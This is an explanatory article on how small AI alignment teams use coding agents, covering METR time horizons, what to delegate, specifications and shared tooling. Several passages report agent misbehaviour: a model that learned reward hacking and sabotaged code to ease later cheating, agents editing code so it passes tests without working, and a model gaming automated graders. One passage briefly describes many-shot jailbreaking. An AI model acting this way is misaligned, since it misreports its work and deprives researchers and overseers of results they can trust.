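# AI coding assistants and agents in small alignment research teams

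## Coding agents and the work of a small alignment team

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they pursue something else. Some of this research is theoretical. In empirical work, researchers take an existing language model, change its training, instructions or environment, and measure how its behaviour changes. These experiments consist largely of software that prepares the data, trains the model, asks it questions and scores its answers. In a team of a few people, the person who had the idea for an experiment usually writes this software too.

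Since 2024, language models have taken on a growing share of this programming. A coding assistant is a language-model tool that suggests or writes code on request, and the person runs the code. A coding agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. Anyone can buy access to either, which makes them interesting to small teams, meaning groups of roughly one to fifteen people outside the large laboratories. A large laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable ("frontier") models and has its own safety staff, engineers and computing hardware.

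### One experiment, step by step

Emergent misalignment, which Owain Evans and others brought to the field's attention in 2025, gives a good idea of what these experiments look like. A developer trains a model on something narrowly bad, perhaps by accident, and the model then misbehaves in many unrelated tasks. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) singled out a case from Anthropic, where Monte MacDiarmid and others trained a model in production coding environments. The model learned reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. When working as a coding agent, it also sabotaged code so that it and other agents could reward-hack more easily later.

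Suppose a team of three people wants to know whether such spreading also happens in small open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The team and its figures are invented. It starts with a question, designs the experiments, writes the code, runs it, analyzes the results and writes them up.

The team wants to know whether fine-tuning, a short further round of training, on examples that share one fault produces unwanted behaviour on topics the examples don't cover. It picks 3 models and 4 narrow datasets, one of which might contain code with security holes. Each pairing of a model with a dataset is a condition, so there are 12 conditions. Training is partly random. For instance, a random-number generator sets the order in which the model sees the examples, and the number that starts the generator is called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seeds can produce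 models that behave differently, so a single run can't separate the effect of a dataset from chance. The team therefore runs every condition with 5 seeds, for a total of 60 runs. A set of runs of one experiment with varying settings, such as model, dataset or seed, is called a sweep. The team also has to choose a comparison (the same three models before fine-tuning), the questions to ask each model, and a rule for which answers count as unwanted.

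The next step is writing the code. One script converts the four datasets to a common format, another does the fine-tuning, a third asks the models the questions and stores their answers, and a fourth scores the answers. A launcher starts the sixty runs and restarts any that crash. None of this is new science, but a mistake in any part of it can change the result.

The runs take computing time and patience. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does something similar on a larger scale whenever it tests a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should in theory take about a day. In practice the process takes at least one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and suspicious runs have to be checked. The invented team has fewer runs but also fewer people to keep them running.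 After the runs, the team computes the rate of unwanted answers in each condition, checks how much the five seeds disagree, reads a sample of the raw answers to see whether the scoring rule flagged the right ones, and writes up the result.

### From completion to agents that work for hours

The share of this chain that a tool can take over has changed every year since 2024. The common tools that year were completion and chat. Completion finishes the line a programmer is typing. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* compares it to predictive text and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of coding as "tab tab tab", after the key that accepts a suggestion. In chat, the programmer describes a problem in plain language and gets code or advice back. The model had no direct access to the machine, so a member of the invented team would have pasted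 an error message into the chat window, copied the proposed fix into the script, run it, and returned with the next error. Agents already existed. Devin, in private beta in March 2024, solved around 14% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults. Gleave called that impressive for its time but too low to be useful.

In 2025 the tools began to run the code themselves. Anthropic released Claude Code in February. In May, GitHub added an agent to Copilot and OpenAI launched its Codex agent, which handles several tasks in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated environment where code cannot affect real systems). An agent can write a fine-tuning script, run it on a few examples, read the error, fix the script and try again, without the researcher copying and pasting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claude Code at its launch, passed 50% on SWE-bench, according to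 Gleave, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 74% by late November. According to Gradient Institute, software developers found that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 could build production software fairly reliably with only partial supervision.

A coding agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files, instructions and limits. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the choice of harness can affect an agent's performance. In January 2026, METR (2026) ran the same five models on the same tasks in two harnesses, its own Vivaria and the open-source Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference.

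Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does alignment research. At the end of 2025, within about a week of the release of Opus 4.5, he said that everyone on its team was using coding agents, including many people outside the technical staff, who could now make simple project websites. None of this had been true a year earlier. Yet he found AI "only a modest boost" to his own productivity, less than he would expect from a technology about to replace him. The head of an organisation spends much of the day on things other than code, so his experience may understate what his engineers gained. However, a METR trial from earlier in 2025 found that experienced developers were slower with AI tools while believing they were faster. Gleave also said that his engineers still frequently saw agents cheat, for example by changing code so that it passed its tests without working, and had to monitor the agents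 "quite carefully".

By 2026 a person could hand a coding agent work that would take a skilled human hours. In February, Willison (2026) quoted the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how this changes research. To see whether an idea was promising, Papailiopoulos used to put together a rough experiment himself or ask a student to run one. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer after a few days of GPU time (time on the processors that train and run models), with almost no human effort. He was describing the quick first test used to decide whether to go deeper, and he did not say how often the first answer was right.

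Cheating also persists. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (late November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

### METR's time horizons

The most common yardstick for this change is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR first estimates how long an expert needs for each task in its suite, mostly by paying people to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives the model six attempts at every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve has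 the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *p* is the model's chance of success and METR chooses *h* and *b* to fit the model's record. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, by a factor of 4^(1/b). With *b* = 1 it would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

The table gives METR's estimates for some widely used models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. The others date from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake in March that affected its measurements.

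| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
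| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days.

The last interval in the table is very wide because METR's suite had too few hard tasks. In January, 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31. When a model solves nearly every task, the results give little evidence of where its limit lies. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Claims that a spring 2026 model had a horizon of 20 or 40 hours on that suite are therefore unreliable.

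Even below 16 hours the individual figures are soft. METR (2026) estimated in March that errors in the assumed task lengths might inflate the best models' 50% horizons by enough that correcting them would cut the figures by about 30%, though it could not exclude anything from no cut to 60%. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a bias in the other direction: counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, so the trend looks sturdier than any point on it. (The analysis is itself an example of the new way of working. AI wrote practically all of its code.)

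Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for models, whereas beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the table falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later, smaller multiples were probably harder to achieve.

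A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human hours are those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a team member who knows the code would need fewer. An agent's odds on a particular 12-hour task may also be much better or worse than even. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest, so trying again often does not help. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, whereas the invented team's central question, whether an answer is an instance of the unwanted behaviour, is not of this kind.

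Agents' results are more modest in records of actual research work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report on the company's own staff, found that agents finished 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in March 2026 and 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used such data to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because insiders get more done in an hour than newcomers, so the horizons are not in the same units. Naam cites an estimate that this accounts for up to a factor of ten. The rest is harder to explain away, and the lower figures are the safer guide for a team deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight.

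METR has since changed its tasks, and it published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week. The new suite also includes open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is a large part of what an alignment team does, and its own researchers judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

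### What a small team lacks

Compared with a large laboratory, the hypothetical team mainly lacks engineers. The same three people choose the research question, write the launcher and work out why a run stopped, while a laboratory can give the last two jobs to specialists. A laboratory also has shared infrastructure, such as training code, job schedulers and evaluation libraries, that one group maintains and every project uses. Public software can replace some of this. Inspect, for example, is a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that a team of three can use just as METR does. METR moved to it after building Vivaria and running it from 2023.

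An agent may write the code for the sixty fine-tuning runs in an afternoon, but the runs need as many GPU-hours as before, and Papailiopoulos's nearly effortless first answers still took days of GPU time. The agents also cost money. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October 2026, at list prices.

Finally, small teams lack early access to models. METR investigated Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and attributed much of the staff's gains to unreleased internal models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders work with commercial models or open ones. Gleave considers open models a big benefit to independent researchers. In late 2025, they trailed the best proprietary models but easily beat those from a year or two earlier.

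Coding agents relieve the shortage of engineers most directly. Whether they also narrow the gap between a small team and a laboratory depends on which gains more. To use invented figures again, a laboratory's safety group might finish 20 experiments in the time that the team of three finishes 2. If agents triple the output of both, the counts become 60 and 6, so the small team gets far more done but the laboratory is still ten times ahead. The ratio falls only if the small team's multiplier is larger. That is plausible, since the small team was the one held up by engineering, but the laboratory has stronger agents and more money to run them.

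Gleave also raised the possibility that coding agents could speed up the building of powerful models more than the research on keeping them safe, in small teams and large laboratories alike. Benchmarks show fairly quickly whether an agent has made a model more capable. Alignment work is harder to measure, and an agent that has learned to reward-hack might undermine it without anyone noticing. People could then trust agents with capabilities work but not with alignment work.

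## Which research work to hand to an agent

The three people in the invented team can't trust an agent with a whole experiment, but they gain little by writing every script themselves, so they have to decide step by step what to delegate. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about the same choice and interviewed 53 of them. They gave Claude work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project or boring, and they kept the high-level design and whatever called for taste. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. The survey dates from August 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so that fraction is probably too low now, though the reasons for keeping or delegating a task are less dated.

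Some engineers delegated code whose quality didn't matter, and one gave throwaway research code as an example. This criterion transfers badly to research. In an alignment experiment, a team may run a scoring script only once, but the result goes into the paper, so the script has to be correct even if the code is ugly.

### Sorting the tasks

For most tasks, a team can decide whether to use an agent by asking whether the result is easy to check, how long one run takes, and how much judgement the design needs.

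A good check takes much less time than doing the work and catches the mistakes that matter. To check a script that converts a dataset, the team can count the examples before and after and read twenty of them. Checking an explanation of why a model misbehaves may take another experiment. If the team can't name a good check before the agent starts, it should split the task until some part has one, give that part to the agent, and do the rest itself.

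The length of a run determines how often an agent can try something, look at the result and correct itself. In an eight-hour night, an agent that does one run at a time gets 48 attempts if each run takes ten minutes and two if each takes four hours. The team can let the agent iterate alone on short runs, but before a long run the agent should get a tiny version working and a person should look at it.

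Judgement covers the choices that no test can settle. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that these choices are the main bottleneck in alignment research. Someone has to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide which questions matter. Africa expects AI to help with brainstorming but not to replace the person deciding whether a precise question still captures the original worry. A person should therefore make these choices, write them down, and give them to the agent as instructions.

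For the emergent misalignment experiment, the sorting comes out roughly like this:

| Step | Cheap check? | One run | Judgement | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question, models and datasets | No, a poor choice shows up only at the end | Weeks | Much | People |
| Write the test questions and the rule for unwanted answers | Only by reading many answers | Minutes | Much | People, with suggestions from an agent |
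| Convert the datasets | Yes, count and read examples | Seconds | Little | Agent |
| Write the fine-tuning script | Partly, because some mistakes cause no crash | Minutes on a sample, hours in full | Some | Agent, and a person reads the code |
| Write the script that collects answers | Yes, compare a few stored answers with the model's output | Minutes | Little | Agent |
| Write the script that scores answers | Yes, once people have scored a sample by hand | Minutes | Little, once the rule exists | Agent |
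| Write the launcher | Yes, stop a run on purpose and see if it restarts | Minutes | Little | Agent |
| Carry out the 60 runs | Partly | Hours | Little | Agent, after a person approves a test run |
| Compute rates and the spread across seeds | Yes, recompute one condition by hand | Seconds | Little | Agent |
| Read raw answers and interpret the result | No | Hours of reading | Much | People |
| Write up the claims | No | Days | Much | People |

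Scoring takes up two rows because deciding what counts as an unwanted answer needs judgement, while applying that rule to thousands of answers needs very little. The team can check the script by comparing its labels with their own on a hundred answers.

The fine-tuning script is the most dangerous of these tasks to hand to an agent. Suppose a length limit in the script cuts off the faulty part of every training example. The script runs, the training statistics look normal, and the models come out almost unchanged. The team then reports that small open models resist emergent misalignment. An hour spent reading the script, or the examples as the model receives them, would reveal the error.

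### Very large tasks with cheap checks

How easily work can be checked matters more than one might expect when deciding what to hand to an agent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that agents can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks if a program can verify the work quickly and no new ideas are needed. On such a task, an agent can write a set of tests and then work for a very long time on passing them. When it makes a mistake, a test fails and the agent tries again, so a bad decision that would ruin another project only causes a delay. Companies can also train models more easily on tasks that a program can check. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most sharply when the agent can no longer check its own work, even if the company could check it during training.

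He estimated that on 1 March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks, provided the agents could spend about what the human work would cost. That was around twenty times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected a factor of four. For the end of 2026 he predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

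The estimate falls this far because the success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks, as it did for GPT-5 on METR's suite. To succeed on nine tasks in ten, an agent also has to complete most of the awkward ones, and Greenblatt points out that some software, such as systems in which many processes run at once, is hard to build by small corrections. On METR's logistic curve, the 90% horizon is *h* / 9^(1/b), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steep the curve is. As an illustration, if *b* is 1, the 90% horizon is a ninth of the 50% horizon. If *b* is 0.5, it is an 81st, so a 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, becomes a 90% horizon of about 25 hours. A drop from years to days requires a very flat curve, and on a flat curve task length is a poor guide to whether the agent will finish. The quality of the tests is probably a better guide.

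Some of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own projects. He wrote software to coordinate agents and had them work on two programs that would take people 3 to 30 years to build, with an hour or two of written guidance. He estimated that the agents did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. One program came close to a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. The code quality was low, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and nudge them to continue. He didn't disclose what the programs were, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

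*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code are free to download and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the environment, because agents that work alone will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is "nearly perfect". When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux build, he had GCC, an established compiler, handle most of the files so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. The compiler still has serious limits. Its output is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off, and towards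 the end new features frequently broke old ones.

Greenblatt also cited forthcoming results from METR and the research institute Epoch AI, and Rein (2026) announced the first of them in April in *MirrorCode*. The full benchmark, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, requires an agent to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, a task that Epoch AI estimates would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, and the model may have seen the original code in training, though Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results. When The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* appeared, Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with a solve rate of only 56%, even with nearly ideal checks.

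A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* objected that such tasks are also easy to split up. Many people who each knew little about a project could finish it in stints of a few days, because each could pick a failing test and fix it. Measured by how long any one person needs to stay, the horizon might be a few days or a week. Greenblatt found this reasonably likely, but he replied that AI with even a week's horizon could speed up research a lot. I think the objection is right about why these projects worked, so a small team can improve an agent's chances by cutting a job into pieces that each have their own test.

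Little research is like this, in Greenblatt's view, because most of it needs either expensive experiments to verify or taste to design and interpret. He does include writing faster versions of an exactly specified experiment, which the agent can compare with a slow version known to be correct, as well as internal tools and experiments on prompts with a good, cheap benchmark. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* makes a similar distinction between developer agents, which have to produce working software, and experimenter agents, which have to produce valid conclusions and have less training data and fewer benchmarks. In the invented experiment, writing the scripts is developer work, while answering the question about small models is experimenter work.

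Greenblatt has also tried to automate small safety projects. His system completed straightforward work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would, since the extra labour was cheap.

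### What happened when the runs got longer

Dan Braun's experience shows how quickly a task can move from one category to another. Braun, who published *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* in June 2025, worked on parameter decomposition, which tries to break a neural network's parameters into simpler, understandable parts. His team mostly tested methods on toy models, tiny networks built for the purpose. They ran a sweep, studied the metrics and figures, then ran another sweep or changed the training method.

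With more than 20 possible loss functions (formulas that define what the training tries to minimise) and other variations, the number of sweeps to choose from was very large. Braun thought that a fleet of agents could each run a few rounds of sweeps while people reviewed a selection of the results and chose where to look next. He estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make the work 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year earlier. He had already seen a speedup of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times in the last month or two.

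Two months later he cut the forecast to 1.5 to 2 times. The research agenda was the same, but the team had moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the metrics had become vaguer, and the team had to think harder about which variants were worth running. He still thought the higher figure was right for the earlier work, but said he had generalised too far from that work.

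All of these numbers are one researcher's estimates, not measurements. Checking, run length and judgement changed together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most, though Braun blames the longer training and the less clear evaluations. Agents have improved since 2025 and could probably do more of the thinking now, but training runs still take a long time. Anyone planning a project from its pilot should expect something similar. If the invented team pilots its experiment on the smallest model with a single seed, an agent will look much more useful that week than during the full sweep.

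### Deciding what to build and how

The largest dataset on how people divide work with a coding agent comes from a vendor, Anthropic. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

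Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. This is different from coding skill. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. A session was a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation.

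Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, with users from the same broad occupational group. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert sessions reached verified success. Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

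This is encouraging for an alignment team because it suggests that someone who understands the experiment but is a mediocre programmer can direct an agent nearly as well as an engineer. But Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people who don't program believe they can use it. Its own model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and frequent corrections to the user may make a session look both inexpert and unsuccessful. Anthropic concedes that it could not see whether anyone later used the code. A fine-tuning script that truncates its training examples could pass every test, get committed, and count as a verified success.

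### Delegating all the code

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advises participants in a 30-hour research project to leave all the coding to AI. Its *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* argues that they don't have time to learn both engineering and research, and that they should practise research taste, which develops through many rounds of choosing an experiment and being surprised by the result. It adds that less coding leaves more time for experiments and writing, and that directing AI is itself a useful skill. BlueDot suggests that participants who worry the code won't do what they intended ask the same model to summarise it, and question the model until they are confident.

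The cost shows up in a randomised trial. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 people who regularly used Python two short tasks with a library they had never used. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower, with the largest gap on debugging questions, and did not finish significantly faster. (Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen was there on a fellowship, so a commercial motive would if anything have pushed the other way.)

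How people used the assistant made a large difference:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify the code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
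| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect the people rather than the approaches. Still, the two people with the best scores did roughly what BlueDot recommends, and they took less than five minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Asking the model questions seems a good way to learn what the code does.

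Asking the model about its code is a weaker way to find out whether the code is right. GPT-4o could write correct solutions to both tasks, so the participants were asking about code that worked. In a research project, a model that misunderstood the experiment when it wrote the script may repeat the misunderstanding when it explains the script. A participant in a 30-hour sprint is also likely to be a novice at the task, and novices did worst in Anthropic's data.

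For a first project I would still follow BlueDot's advice, since the main product is the participant's experience and little depends on the result. The advice fits less well for a team that intends to publish for years. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents harm learning even more than chat does, because agents require less thought from the user, though they didn't test this. At least one of the three people in the invented team needs to be able to open the fine-tuning script and notice, without help, that the examples are too short.

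## Getting experiment code written

Reading a finished script can catch errors such as truncated training examples, but a team can catch most of them earlier by having the code written in steps. The team first writes a specification and gives the agent standing instructions for the project. It then starts from code that other researchers have already debugged, reproduces a known result, and does one tiny run before building the new experiment. Agents can do most of the typing throughout. Skipping a step seldom makes a program crash, so the problem tends to show up days later, in the results.

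### The specification

A specification states, in a page or less, what the code must do, what it must leave alone and how the team will know it works. Without one, an agent makes plausible guesses about the missing details and keeps going. The team notices these guesses when the settings file contains a number nobody remembers choosing, or when two members describe the same experiment differently.

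*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes guesses like these by agents helping people reproduce published results. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of a dataset until the person told it to consult the paper. Another used the settings in the code repository, although the task was to reproduce the paper's results.

For its fine-tuning script, the invented team might write this:

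- Purpose: fine-tune one model on one dataset with one seed, so that the team can compare its answers with those of the original model.
- Inputs: model name, dataset file, seed, learning rate, number of examples, output folder.
- Training data: use every example once, in an order set by the seed. Follow the conversation format that the model's developer specifies, including the marker that ends an answer. Never shorten an example. If any are too long, stop and report how many.
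- Outputs: the trained model, the training loss at every step, all settings, the version of the code, and a text file showing the first 20 examples exactly as the model received them.
- Off limits: the dataset files, the test questions and the scoring rule.
- Finished when: a run on 20 examples completes within ten minutes, two runs with the same seed use the same order, and a person has read the text file.
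- Stop and ask: if the same error survives three attempts, or if a full run would take more than four hours.

The ban on shortening examples, together with the text file, would expose truncated data in minutes. The last entry borrows from the instructions Nadgir and colleagues gave their agents. The agents could change only what was needed to make the code run, such as package versions and file paths, and never its scientific logic. They had to report exact numbers, and after two or three failed attempts at the same error they had to stop and explain the problem. In one session the code kept exhausting a region of memory. The agent stopped and suggested the older version of R that the project's README called for, and once the user agreed, the code ran. The user said that following the README from the start would have saved over half an hour.

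### The project instruction file

Claude Code and Codex read a text file of standing instructions at the start of every session, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Without it, corrections from one session don't carry over to the next, so the team ends up repeating them or finds that two sessions saved their results in different places.

There is little evidence that instruction files such as AGENTS.md help agents produce better code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.21). Model-generated files lowered it slightly. Instruction files also raised costs by over 20% on average, because the agents followed them and so explored and tested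 more. Repository overviews, which are common in these files, did not help.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared two agents with and without instruction files on up to 17 tasks each and also found no measurable effect on correctness. The study was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point difference about four times in ten, but the near misses give a reason to believe the result. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. The repository's instruction file would not have prevented that mistake, though a more exact specification might have.

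One project in the study did benefit from its file, which warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in about a quarter less time. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain, but it is plausible that the warning saved time by reducing full test runs.

Both studies used hidden tests to score agents on ordinary software, but a research team wants the file largely for rules that such tests don't check. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that the README lacks. For the invented team, five lines might be enough: the command for a tiny run, a warning that full training takes hours, the folder for results, the files the agent must not edit, and an instruction to store every raw answer. Some researchers also use the file to define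 shorthand. In *tips on leveraging ai for empirical research*, a researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.8, "SOP" tells the agent to work in a separate copy of the code, list its tasks before starting, run the experiment through a particular tool and present the results in a browsable form.

### Shared tooling

Nearly every experiment on language models needs code that sends thousands of questions to a model, retries the ones that fail and stores the answers. If an agent rewrites this code for each project, each version has its own bugs. Results that should match then differ, for example because one script added an extra instruction to every question.

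In early 2025, John Hughes and Ethan Perez released two code repositories with *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* to save newcomers from writing this code themselves. Hughes is an independent alignment researcher, and Perez, his collaborator, mentors alongside Anthropic's alignment researchers in MATS, an alignment training programme. The safety-tooling repository contains code for querying many models at a controlled rate, fine-tuning them and filling in prompt templates. The safety-examples repository is a template that researchers copy at the start of a project, with examples of how to use the shared tools. Hughes and Perez also recommend Inspect, which has many of the same features and also supports agents and using models to grade other models' answers.

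In his advice on choosing collaborators, Perez puts 70% of the weight on "getting ideas to work quickly", a judgement from experience rather than a measurement. This priority explains the workflow around these repositories. A project starts in "de-risk mode", in which the researcher tries to answer the most important question with as little engineering as possible, usually in a notebook, a document in which code can be run piece by piece. Perez does about 75% of his work in this mode. His group first tested many-shot jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of compliance, in a notebook of about 50 lines.

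When an idea survives early testing and needs several people or a lot of compute, the project moves to "extended project mode", with proper scripts, tests and code review. The switch is worth the trouble because a single bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of runs. In both modes, Hughes and Perez keep a dated folder for every experiment. Before starting one, they ask what result they expect, whether to try one model and one dataset first, and whether they are changing too many things at once.

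The guide is a starting point from 2025, and agents have since taken over much of what it teaches. Much of its advice is for people writing code themselves, such as tips on terminal shortcuts and on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. It describes Devin, which then cost $500 a month, as a promising agent that once got stuck because it was using the wrong version of Python. (The release notes for *safety-research/safety-tooling* list a change in which Devin added support for new models.) In the account of working with Opus 4.8, the researcher describes an idea, and an agent runs the whole experiment on a rented GPU and returns a report. The researcher no longer writes the notebook, prepares the machine, starts the jobs or drafts the first write-up, but did have to build a small tool for starting and stopping rented machines because Opus 4.8 often struggled with that.

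The engineering habits of extended mode have held up better. According to the later account, an experiment should give the same output from the same inputs, resume after a crash without repeating finished work, show what is running and what has failed, keep its outputs, and record how each output was made. Hughes and Perez had already recommended most of this, and it matters more when nobody is watching the run. But speed at writing code probably separates researchers less than it did in 2025. Papailiopoulos, whom Willison quoted, already leaves his quick first tests to Claude Code, and in the later account, reviewing the agent's work takes the most time.

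### Tools that agents know badly

Shared tools help only if the agent can use them. Models are trained on far more code that uses PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, than code that uses interpretability libraries, which are for studying what happens inside a model. In 2025, participants in a project under SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, found that agents made small mistakes with PyTorch, such as using an argument that some versions lack, but misunderstood how interpretability libraries worked as a whole. The agents kept misusing NNsight, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activity, even when they had working examples.

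The participants proposed five things that someone could build in between a week and three months:

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | What someone would build |
|---|---|---|
| Single-file packages | The agent sees too little of a large codebase | One file with a library's code, minus clutter such as long change logs |
| Searchable documentation | Many safety libraries have no reference pages that coding tools can search | A system that generates such pages automatically |
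| Package guides | The agent repeats its mistakes in every session | A guide that an agent writes from its own errors while attempting real tasks, and that a fresh agent then tests |
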